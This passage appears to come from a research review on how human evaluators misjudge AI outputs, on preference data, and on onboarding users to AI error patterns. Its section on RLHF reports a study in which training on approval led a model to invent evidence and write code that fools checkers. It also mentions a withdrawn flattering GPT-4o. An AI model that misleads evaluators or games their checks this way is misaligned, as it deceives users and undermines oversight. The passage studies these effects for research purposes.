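| Printing | 4 | 5.0% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| Story hour | 4 | 5.0% | 0.125% | 0.625% |

Without a correction, all five topics pass the 5% test. Bonferroni keeps only large-print books, while Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps loans from other libraries. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting any false pattern, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false patterns among those reported. Benjamini–Hochberg usually suits a search better when its findings will be checked further. Pitre and colleagues used it for 252 tests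 of how team size, roles and other design choices affected failures. If none of those choices had mattered, about 13 tests would still have passed at the 5% level without a correction.

### Confirmation on fresh cases

A correction makes a false pattern less likely, but the 70% error rate for large-print books is probably still an overestimate. The librarians picked the topic because it had the most errors, and some of those may have been due to chance. To get a fairer estimate, they should settle the definition of the group and then collect new answers that weren't used in the search.

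Suppose they collect 20 and find seven wrong, or 35%. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small groups, gives a range of plausible rates. With an observed rate $\hat p$, a sample of $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If seven out of 20 answers about large-print books are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 18% to 57%. The overall error rate of 15% falls just below that range, so large-print books are probably a real weakness, but the librarians can't tell whether it is slight or severe. If 35 out of 100 new answers were wrong, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 45%.

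When collecting new answers is difficult, people can set aside part of the original data before they look for patterns. *SubROC* (2025) describes a tool that searches for unusual groups in one part of the data and tests them on the other, with a correction for the number of groups. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how much this helps, using a model's results on 115 questions and 41 properties of those questions, such as subject. They shuffled the errors at random many times, so that any pattern they found had to be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit found at least one pattern in 4.6% of the shuffled sets, and in 1.4% when the pattern also had to appear in the questions set aside. The researchers' own method, which compares each property with randomly shuffled versions of it, found false patterns more often, in 23.0% of the sets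 without that requirement and 8.5% with it.

On the real results, none of the 41 properties passed. The model may still have had weaknesses, because the sample was small and half of it went to the second check. In simulations of the same size, the researchers' method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points only 3.8% of the time. That rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 46 or 47 points. For a suspected weakness in a small group, collecting more cases of that kind is therefore usually better than splitting a small collection in two.

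Testing a pattern on fresh cases helps rule out chance, but not a faulty measurement. If the answer-extraction program reads "2.000" as 2 rather than two thousand, it will make the same mistake on a thousand new French answers, and the false pattern will pass the test with a very narrow interval. Someone should read a few of the fresh failures before counting them.

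## Which misjudgements do evaluators themselves repeat?

Evaluators' own error patterns are hard to find without an answer key. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students who worked with AI rated 790 of 962 outputs (82.2%) as perfect and only five as containing a major hallucination. Those counts can't show how many errors the students missed. The students' confidence wouldn't help much in finding the missed errors either, because they were more confident when they called an output perfect than when they noticed minor flaws.

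The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors or carefully checked the outputs themselves, such as the study of wildlife articles described earlier. Other experiments have tested whether particular features of an output cause people to misjudge it.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI outputs to see whether people would notice fewer errors. Five language models, all now very old, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowd workers then marked which kinds of error each output contained. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of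 error themselves.

The table shows how far the crowd workers' error rates fell below the researchers', in percentage points.

| Tone | Factual errors | Misrepresenting the request |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| No instruction | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| Assertive | 22.3 | 16.9 |

Crowd workers underreported errors regardless of tone, but they underreported factual errors four times as much in assertive outputs as in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

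These gaps probably understate how many errors people missed. If crowd workers miss 30 errors in 100 outputs and wrongly flag ten good outputs, the gap is only 20 points. The answer key isn't independent of the study, because the people who made it also designed the experiment. The comparison also leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% when the models had to sound cautious.

The researchers expected complex language to have a similar effect, since long words can make a writer seem knowledgeable, but the shortfall in factual errors was smaller for complex language (14.3 points) than for simple language (19.8 points). The complex outputs contained fewer factual errors, and the crowd workers failed to notice the difference. They did, however, underestimate how repetitive the complex and assertive outputs were.

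### One impression for every criterion

Evaluators who score an output on ten criteria may be recording a single overall impression. To check that crowd workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that the model had written for a different request. The workers should have marked it down for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which the instructions told them to judge regardless of the request. They marked it down for relevance, factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that people decide early that an output is bad and then assume it contains more errors of every kind.

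A fault that evaluators notice easily can create a false error pattern in another category. If the library's assistant often answers the wrong question, evaluators may also report that it often gets its facts wrong.

Overall scores can also give too little weight to factual errors. A separate group of crowd workers rated outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Factual errors may have counted for less because checking a detail such as a date takes effort, whereas a refusal is obvious.

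In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw evaluators merge their criteria in much the same way. Three academics judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two colleagues then analysed their scores and comments. The evaluators confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. They also rewarded dense answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist.

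Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words, while another chatbot, Le Chat, used 386. The analysts thought the length and many references gave Gemini's answer an illusion of validity, which the evaluators didn't always criticise. Elsewhere, an evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. In another case, Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter mentioned in the question didn't exist but then speculated about recent changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

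This is weak evidence about length itself. The study had only three evaluators and did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, so they may have been responding to useful detail in the longer answers. The study does suggest that expertise offers limited protection, since all three evaluators were researchers familiar with its purpose.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) comes closer to separating content from presentation. Participants evaluated a human's and an AI system's notes on ableist language. They judged the two annotators similarly sentence by sentence, with average agreement of 72.3%. But when asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human, and the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the difference to the AI's style and structure, although confirming this would require presenting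 both sets of notes in the same style. Preferring notes that are easier to read is not a mistake, but a developer would be wrong to treat that preference as evidence that the AI's notes were more accurate.

### What happens when a model learns from approval

In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. A model trained to earn high ratings could therefore learn to write assertively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then adjust the language model to score well with it.

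In one task, the model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether its choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers used two reward models for the questions. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

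The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people approved. It covers only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
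| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up giving the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

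The examples show what evaluators relied on. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and one argument switched from defending answer A to defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and one included invented statistics that an evaluator found persuasive. The students judging programs looked for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list, and then tried a few simple inputs. The trained model made fewer of those slips, its code was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, yet it was better at passing the students' checks.

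The training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 482. Because the model then lacked the information to answer most of the questions, and the reward model received none of the passage, the model could do little except guess and argue well.

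Chandna and colleagues repeated the second of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the first set-up or the human evaluations. In the programming task, the software had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and other flaws explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply that such cuts are common in practice, and that people with little time can't check long articles either.

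The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training made the model misleading. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human approval can reward misleading behaviour, as may have happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But the criticism hardly affects what the experiment showed about evaluators, because people with the passage in front of them accepted around two thirds of the wrong arguments, however the model came to write them.

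### Experts and planted errors

In a more recent test of experts, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) planted errors in the scores an AI system gave to teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores, from 1 to 5, with its reasons, and recorded how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points. In the instructions, they warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

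After the researchers removed unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained. The experts disagreed with 44% of them and with 10% of the scores that were about right. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.1 and a response criterion ($c$) of about 0.7, meaning the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent but were reluctant to object.

| Planted error | Caught |
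|---|---|
| Praise that was too high | 51% |
| Criticism that was too harsh | 40% |
| Two points out | 29% |
| Three points out | 41% |
| Four points out | 55% |

The experts missed nearly half of the errors that spanned the whole scale, such as a 5 in place of a 1. The difference between praise and criticism is less certain, because it comes from only nine errors of one kind and 17 of the other. Some experts who missed an error may have doubted the AI's score, since marking "3" for agreement counted as a miss. But the experts had already scored every video themselves and could compare the AI's score with their own, so evaluators who see the AI's score first may do worse.

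The answer key is also open to question, because one researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts hadn't agreed closely. Dong and colleagues reduced the problem by planting only errors that people could verify from the video.

Experts can all make the same mistake. The narration in one biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. This error was not planted, and all 12 experts accepted it when they rated the video alone. One remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI correctly flagged the error.

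### How votes reveal habits

Experiments can test only for habits that someone already suspects. To find unsuspected ones, researchers also search preference data, the records of which output people chose from two or more. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists how pairs of answers differ, then checks which differences correlate with people's choices.

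Suppose two chatbots tell a library user how to renew a book. Answer A uses headings and bullet points, while answer B is a friendly paragraph. The method first turns each answer into an embedding and subtracts one from the other. With only two numbers each, A might be (0.7, 0.2) and B (0.3, 0.6), so the difference is (0.4, −0.4). Subtracting removes much of what the answers share, such as the subject of renewals, and keeps what distinguishes them. (The real embeddings have 1,536 numbers.)

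A reader can't interpret these differences, so the next step converts them into a short list of features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress each difference into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. The network has 32 features but can use only about four for any one pair, which pushes each feature to capture something specific. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. For example, a formatting feature might be +1 for this pair, while most of the other 31 are zero.

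A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is especially strong. To test the description, a second language model uses it to label 300 other pairs without access to the feature's values. The researchers keep a feature only if these labels match its values better than chance would explain, after a Bonferroni correction. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 from principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying data.

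Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature $j$, the researchers fit the equation

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

$y$ is 1 if the person chose answer A, $z_j$ is the value of the feature, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the number of words in A minus the number in B. Both $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ are in standard deviations. $\beta_j$ is positive if people tend to choose answers with more of the feature. The $\gamma$ term accounts for length. Formatted answers are often longer, and people often choose longer answers, so without this term a preference for length could be mistaken for a preference for formatting.

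For example, suppose $\alpha = 0$, $\beta_j = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, and A has one standard deviation more formatting than B. If the answers are equally long, the chance that A wins is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. If A is also one standard deviation longer, the chance is $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%. If A is one standard deviation shorter, the chance is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%.

### What people voted for

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections of preference data, including votes on Reddit comments and data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The changes in win rate are in percentage points and are adjusted for length.

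| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps rather than advice on mindset | +17 |
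| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

A change of +19 is the difference between answers that have more of the feature than the other answer in the pair and answers that have less. Since the order of the two answers is random, a more heavily formatted answer beats a less formatted one of the same length about 60% of the time. Likewise, −31 means that an answer that refuses beats one that doesn't about 35% of the time.

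In the table, people's preference for confident answers varies between collections. Evaluators marked uncertain answers down in HH-RLHF and slightly favoured definite ones on Reddit. But in PRISM, where researchers had encouraged people to discuss topics such as abortion and religion, both definite opinions and refusals to give an opinion lost votes. People may like confident answers to practical questions but dislike them on moral ones. Preferences for other features also reverse between collections. Flippant jokes did well on LMArena and Reddit but badly in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines these collections will train a model on conflicting preferences.

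A collection can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. If the library's assistant never admits that it doesn't know something, votes won't show whether users would welcome such an admission. The seven collections also reveal little about factual misjudgements, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They did this because they wanted to study matters of taste and because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct.

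### How much do the features explain?

The researchers measured how well the features predict votes using AUC. Given one pair in which the person chose A and another in which the person chose B, AUC is the chance that the method gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, which can't list the reasons for the votes it predicts.

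The results behind these averages differ widely between collections. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the list captures most of what anyone could predict. On HH-RLHF the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list misses most of what influenced people there, and developers shouldn't treat it as a full account of those evaluators' habits.

Some people had explained their choices in Community Alignment, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four strongest features for that pair. This is good evidence that the features are related to what people notice, but four features chosen at random from the inactive ones matched 33.3% of the time, so some of the descriptions or some of the matching must be rather loose. People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. Someone who chose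 a formatted answer because it looked professional may sincerely report that it was more helpful.

None of this shows that a feature caused anyone's choice. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that it did, and one of their own results shows why. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost heavily in Community Alignment, probably because people were rejecting irrelevant material. When the researchers read the answers, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the voters described their politics as centre or left. Formatting on LMArena could be misleading in the same way. The equation allows for length but not for accuracy or completeness, so if better models also use more headings, it will attribute some of the preference for their answers to the headings.

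*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State to show that one choice can have several explanations. The student probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and a single choice doesn't rule out that reason. More choices help only if the features sometimes occur separately. If every formatted answer is also more complete, we can't tell from any number of votes whether people wanted the formatting or the completeness.

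### A list of written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a different method to infer evaluators' habits from their votes. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to give feedback on outputs. The inverse method starts with the feedback and infers the principles. A language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes reasons why one won, and software then groups and ranks the proposals. The final step tests whether a language model that follows the resulting list can reproduce the original votes.

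Developers can read and edit a short list of principles that reproduces people's votes, but the match doesn't prove that people followed those principles. "Prefer the better organised answer" and "prefer the answer with headings" might reproduce nearly the same votes, although only the second describes a superficial habit.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five collections, taking each method's top ten features per collection. After controlling for length and the method's other features, 43 of their own method's 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the inverse method's 50. When both lists were in the same equation, 34 and 21 remained significant. The inverse method missed the preferences about formatting and unsafe answers on LMArena and tended to produce broader principles, such as answering directly with specifics. It did better on one collection,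 PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint equation, compared with four from the other method. Movva and colleagues developed one of the methods they compared, but their conclusion that the lists can complement each other is fair to both.

### Is the habit a mistake?

A preference becomes a misjudgement when it changes an evaluator's verdict on something unrelated to that preference. In the Community Alignment dataset, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, and neither group was making an error.

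The library could test for this by writing the same facts once as a paragraph and once as a list. If users choose the list, it suits them better. If they also report that the list contains fewer factual errors, they are misjudging it, because the facts are identical. The test would also show whether formatting causes the preference, which votes can't show when the answers differ in other ways too. Hosking and colleagues used a similar design, but their instructions changed the content as well as the tone, so they had to check the true error rates.

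Tone is harder to classify than formatting, because a confident answer might be more likely to be right. If a chatbot hedges when it is unsure, it is sensible for users to trust its confident answers more, but whether this cue works depends on the model. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested it on a small language model that Apple lets apps run on its devices. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 features visible to users, including length, hedging and readability.

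A program using all 15 features could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones (AUC 0.55). The same features worked slightly better on another small model, Ministral (AUC 0.64). The first model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and it did not predict accuracy across a larger set of factual questions, so it is a mistake to trust this model more when it sounds sure. Pandey and colleagues had no human participants, so their study shows that the cues are poor but doesn't show whether people use them.

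Length was useless for predicting whether answers to factual questions were correct, but it had an AUC of 0.68 for mathematics problems, probably because harder problems lead to longer answers. If so, the evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues, who rewarded length, would have been favouring answers that were more likely to be wrong.

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can ask people whether they stand by their habits of judgement. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two experiments with about 450 participants each, one on moral dilemmas and one on choosing films. After each choice, a program stated in plain words what it had inferred about the person's preferences, and participants could confirm, remove or change each statement. Their corrections made the program better at predicting their later choices. An evaluator could use the same procedure to reject a habit,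 for instance by removing the statement "prefers answers with many references". But people can correct only the habits they recognise as mistakes. Someone who believes that confident answers are more accurate will confirm a preference for them.

An evaluator can also stand by a preference that a developer has good reason not to follow. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. They may have got what they wanted, but the result could harm other people.

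The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the altered votes. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test, RewardBench 2, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its results on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. The researchers did not use the new reward model to train a chatbot. The same swap also changed LMArena's ranking. Of 30 chatbots, 16 moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

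Swapping the votes makes sense only when the refusal was right. The library's assistant once refused to recommend a history of poisons to a crime writer, and a vote against that answer would have been correct. The refusal feature appears in 16% of the LMArena pairs, far more than the 1,000 that the researchers changed. Swapping the votes in all of them could teach a model that needless refusals are good answers.

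## Does telling users about error patterns help them?

If people keep accepting the same kind of wrong answer, one remedy is to tell them about it. Many chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Longer explanations can do harm. In the study of wildlife articles described earlier, people who saw an AI's explanation accepted far more wrong answers than people who had the full article.

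It may be better to tell users only about the cases where they rely on the system too much or too little. These differ from the cases where the system is wrong, because users don't need a warning about errors they already catch, and they may need encouragement to use correct answers they tend to ignore.

### Lessons aimed at bad habits

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes IntegrAI, a method for choosing and writing lessons that teach users where a system tends to succeed and fail before they rely on it. This kind of teaching is called onboarding.

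The researchers start by recording what people do. People judge some cases alone, which shows how well they manage without help. They judge others with the AI's answer on the screen and a button for using it, which shows when they rely on it. A program then looks for groups of cases in which a different choice, using the AI or ignoring it, would lead to fewer mistakes. It measures the benefit of a rule for a group $N$ as

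$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\ell(y_i, d_i^{\text{habit}}) - \ell(y_i, d_i^{\text{rule}})\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to case $i$, $d_i^{\text{habit}}$ is the answer the person would give by habit, and $d_i^{\text{rule}}$ is the answer they would give by following the rule. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the gain $G$ is the number of mistakes the rule would prevent minus the number it would cause.

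Suppose a new library employee uses the library's AI assistant to answer six questions about large-print books. Under the proposed rule, the employee would ignore the assistant and search the catalogue instead.

| Question | Assistant | Employee alone | Employee's habit | Loss by habit | Loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Use it | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Use it | 1 | 0 |
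| 3 | Wrong | Right | Use it | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Use it | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Use it | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 2 |

The assistant gets five of the six questions wrong, but the gain is only 2. The employee already ignores the assistant on question 4, can't answer question 5 with or without the rule, and gets question 6 wrong because of the rule. For a colleague who already searches the catalogue for the first four questions, the gain would be −1. Coverage and the error ratio would be the same for both employees, because both measures count only the assistant's errors.

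IntegrAI's groups are neighbourhoods in an embedding space, as in slice discovery. Each group must fall within a size range, most of its cases must call for the same choice, and the gain from following its rule must reach a minimum. IntegrAI adds one group at a time and calculates each new gain as if people already followed the earlier rules, which discourages teaching the same thing twice.

A language model then describes each group, starting from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The program looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the group that fits the description best, and the case inside that fits it worst. It gives both to the language model, asks for a new description, and repeats the process. In one example, the group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather but not the absence of cars, because captions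 rarely mention what isn't there. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description changed and ended up as an "uncongested highway during the night".

Finally, people learn the rules through examples. In each lesson, they judge a case with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the group the case belongs to, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and more cases from that group. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

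### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, and on people answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The traffic light task had 50 participants in each condition, and each participant judged 20 photographs. The table shows average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
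|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points according to these averages, or 5.2 according to the paper's introduction. The improvement was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). The lessons made no difference on exam questions.

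It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement, because people may have learned more from practising with feedback than from the descriptions. Another group practised with feedback on traffic-light photographs chosen by Domino, the slice discovery program described earlier, but received no descriptions or recommendations. They reached 80.4%, which is not significantly better than having no lessons. It isn't clearly worse than IntegrAI's 82.6% either, since the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9. Some of IntegrAI's descriptions were also very vague. One rule applied to "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which would cover most photographs taken from a car.

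The exam result has several possible explanations. People working alone did much worse than the AI, so even when they rightly distrusted it, they often had no better answer. GPT-3.5-turbo also gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer, sometimes openly expressing doubt. Most importantly, everyone in the study saw a card listing the AI's accuracy by subject. It listed 42% for global facts, 44% for moral scenarios and 86% for psychology and sociology. The group that had no lessons therefore already knew much of what the lessons taught, and the study shows only that the lessons didn't help people who already had the card.

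The card for traffic lights was less helpful. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. People could use this only if they already knew whether the photograph contained a traffic light, which was the question they were trying to answer. A pattern is useful as a warning only if people can recognise it before they know the right answer.

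Showing recommendations without lessons seems to have done harm on the exam questions, where accuracy fell by about five points and people took six seconds longer per question. But the fall in accuracy was not significant after the correction (p = 0.101), so it could be due to chance, and the same kind of recommendation went with slightly higher accuracy on traffic lights. The evidence is clearer that recommendations can change behaviour without improving accuracy. After the traffic-light lessons alone, people pressed the button to use the AI's answer 26% of the time. With recommendations added, they pressed it 67% of the time but were no more accurate.

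### Are there patterns worth teaching?

The exam result could mean that teaching people about language models' errors doesn't work. Stringham and colleagues looked for other explanations by checking each stage of the process separately. The models they studied are long out of date, but the questions they asked apply to any model.

The researchers first asked whether a model's errors formed patterns at all, because nobody could remember errors scattered over hundreds of small groups. They used datasets in which every question already had a label, and looked for labels with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong.

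One dataset had 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. GPT-3.5-turbo reached the threshold on five skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o reached it on only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. In health-related exam questions, two subjects accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. So there were patterns to teach, but a user who learned all of them would still have no warning about most of the errors. The researchers also left out one mathematics skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, although a warning about that skill might have been the most useful one for users.

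The comparison between the models suggests that, at any fixed threshold, teachers have fewer error patterns to teach for better models. Users can remember one pattern more easily than five, but learning only one prevents fewer mistakes.

### Can software recover the known patterns?

The labels gave Stringham and colleagues a list of known patterns, so they could test whether four software methods would find those patterns without seeing the labels. For each known pattern, another language model scored how well each method's closest description matched it, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table shows each method's lowest and highest average score across the tests, which covered five models on school mathematics and one model on two sets of exam questions.

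| Method | How it works | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives GPT-4o all the failed questions and asks what they share | 2.86 | 4.47 |
| D5 | Asks how the failed questions differ from the successful ones | 2.40 | 3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Finds groups in an embedding space and refines their descriptions with counterexamples | 2.40 | 3.13 |
| Mapper Graphs | Links overlapping groups in an embedding space and merges neighbours with many errors | 1.67 | 4.53 |

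A score of 4 generally meant the description was detailed enough to teach, while a 3 often meant it left out something important. For example, one known pattern was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that mentioned mixing fractions and whole numbers "in multiplication or division" scored 4. Another, which said the difficulty was mainly in adding and subtracting fractions, scored 2 and would make someone who learned it suspicious of the wrong problems.

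The simplest method did best overall, averaging about 3.6 across its seven tests, but some of its descriptions were still too incomplete to teach. The language model's scores were close to a person's (weighted kappa of 0.84), although the researchers checked this only for the Direct method.

Direct, which was given only failures, did better than D5, which was also given successes. This is surprising because comparing failures with successes is the usual protection against false patterns. The scoring may partly explain the result. Methods gained points for finding known patterns but lost none for adding false ones, so the scores couldn't reflect the main advantage of the comparison. The test was also a little unfair to IntegrAI, which is normally used to find where people's habits need correcting, because it included no data about people.

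Stringham and colleagues suggest that the lessons on exam questions may have failed because the descriptions were poor. But their own experiment with people used the original IntegrAI descriptions and still found a benefit, which complicates this explanation.

### Twenty people learn about GPT-3.5-turbo

Unlike this experiment, the earlier one by Mozannar and colleagues measured how many exam questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. By that measure, a true warning can look useless or even harmful. Suppose a model answers 40% of anatomy questions correctly and a user answers 30%. If a warning persuades the user to work alone, accuracy falls, even though the user was right to doubt the model. In real life, the user could look up the answer or ask someone, but participants in an experiment usually can't.

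Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people to say, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, wouldn't use it or were uncertain. The participants then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The improvement was large (Cohen's *d* = 0.88) and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

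The results differed a great deal between subjects.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted no lesson | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People did worse on the last four subjects after the lessons. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the lessons to questions that the lessons didn't fit. No lesson mentioned moral scenarios, but one said the model was good at sociology, and people may have thought moral questions were similar enough. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw before the lessons, but on only three afterwards. The model's accuracy on moral scenarios in the earlier study was just 44%.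 A lesson about where a model does well can increase overreliance if it isn't clear which questions the lesson covers.

Something other than the lessons could explain the overall improvement. Participants saw the same questions twice, so they had a second chance to think about them. No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so it is unclear how much people would have improved anyway. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers knew personally. The researchers had first tried to recruit strangers online, but only two of the six people in a trial seemed to understand the task, even with rewritten instructions. Ordinary users may therefore find this kind of lesson much harder.

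The scoring is a bigger problem. For questions that fitted no lesson, the right response was to recognise that no lesson applied. Nobody could have known that before the lessons, which explains the 0% and means some of the overall improvement was inevitable. The paper also describes the correct options in the test as those "based on the onboarding". To the extent that the scores reflect this, they measure whether people remembered and applied the lessons, not whether they could predict when the model is wrong. A stronger test would use new questions, score people against the model's actual answers, and include a group that had no lessons.

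### Warnings next to each case

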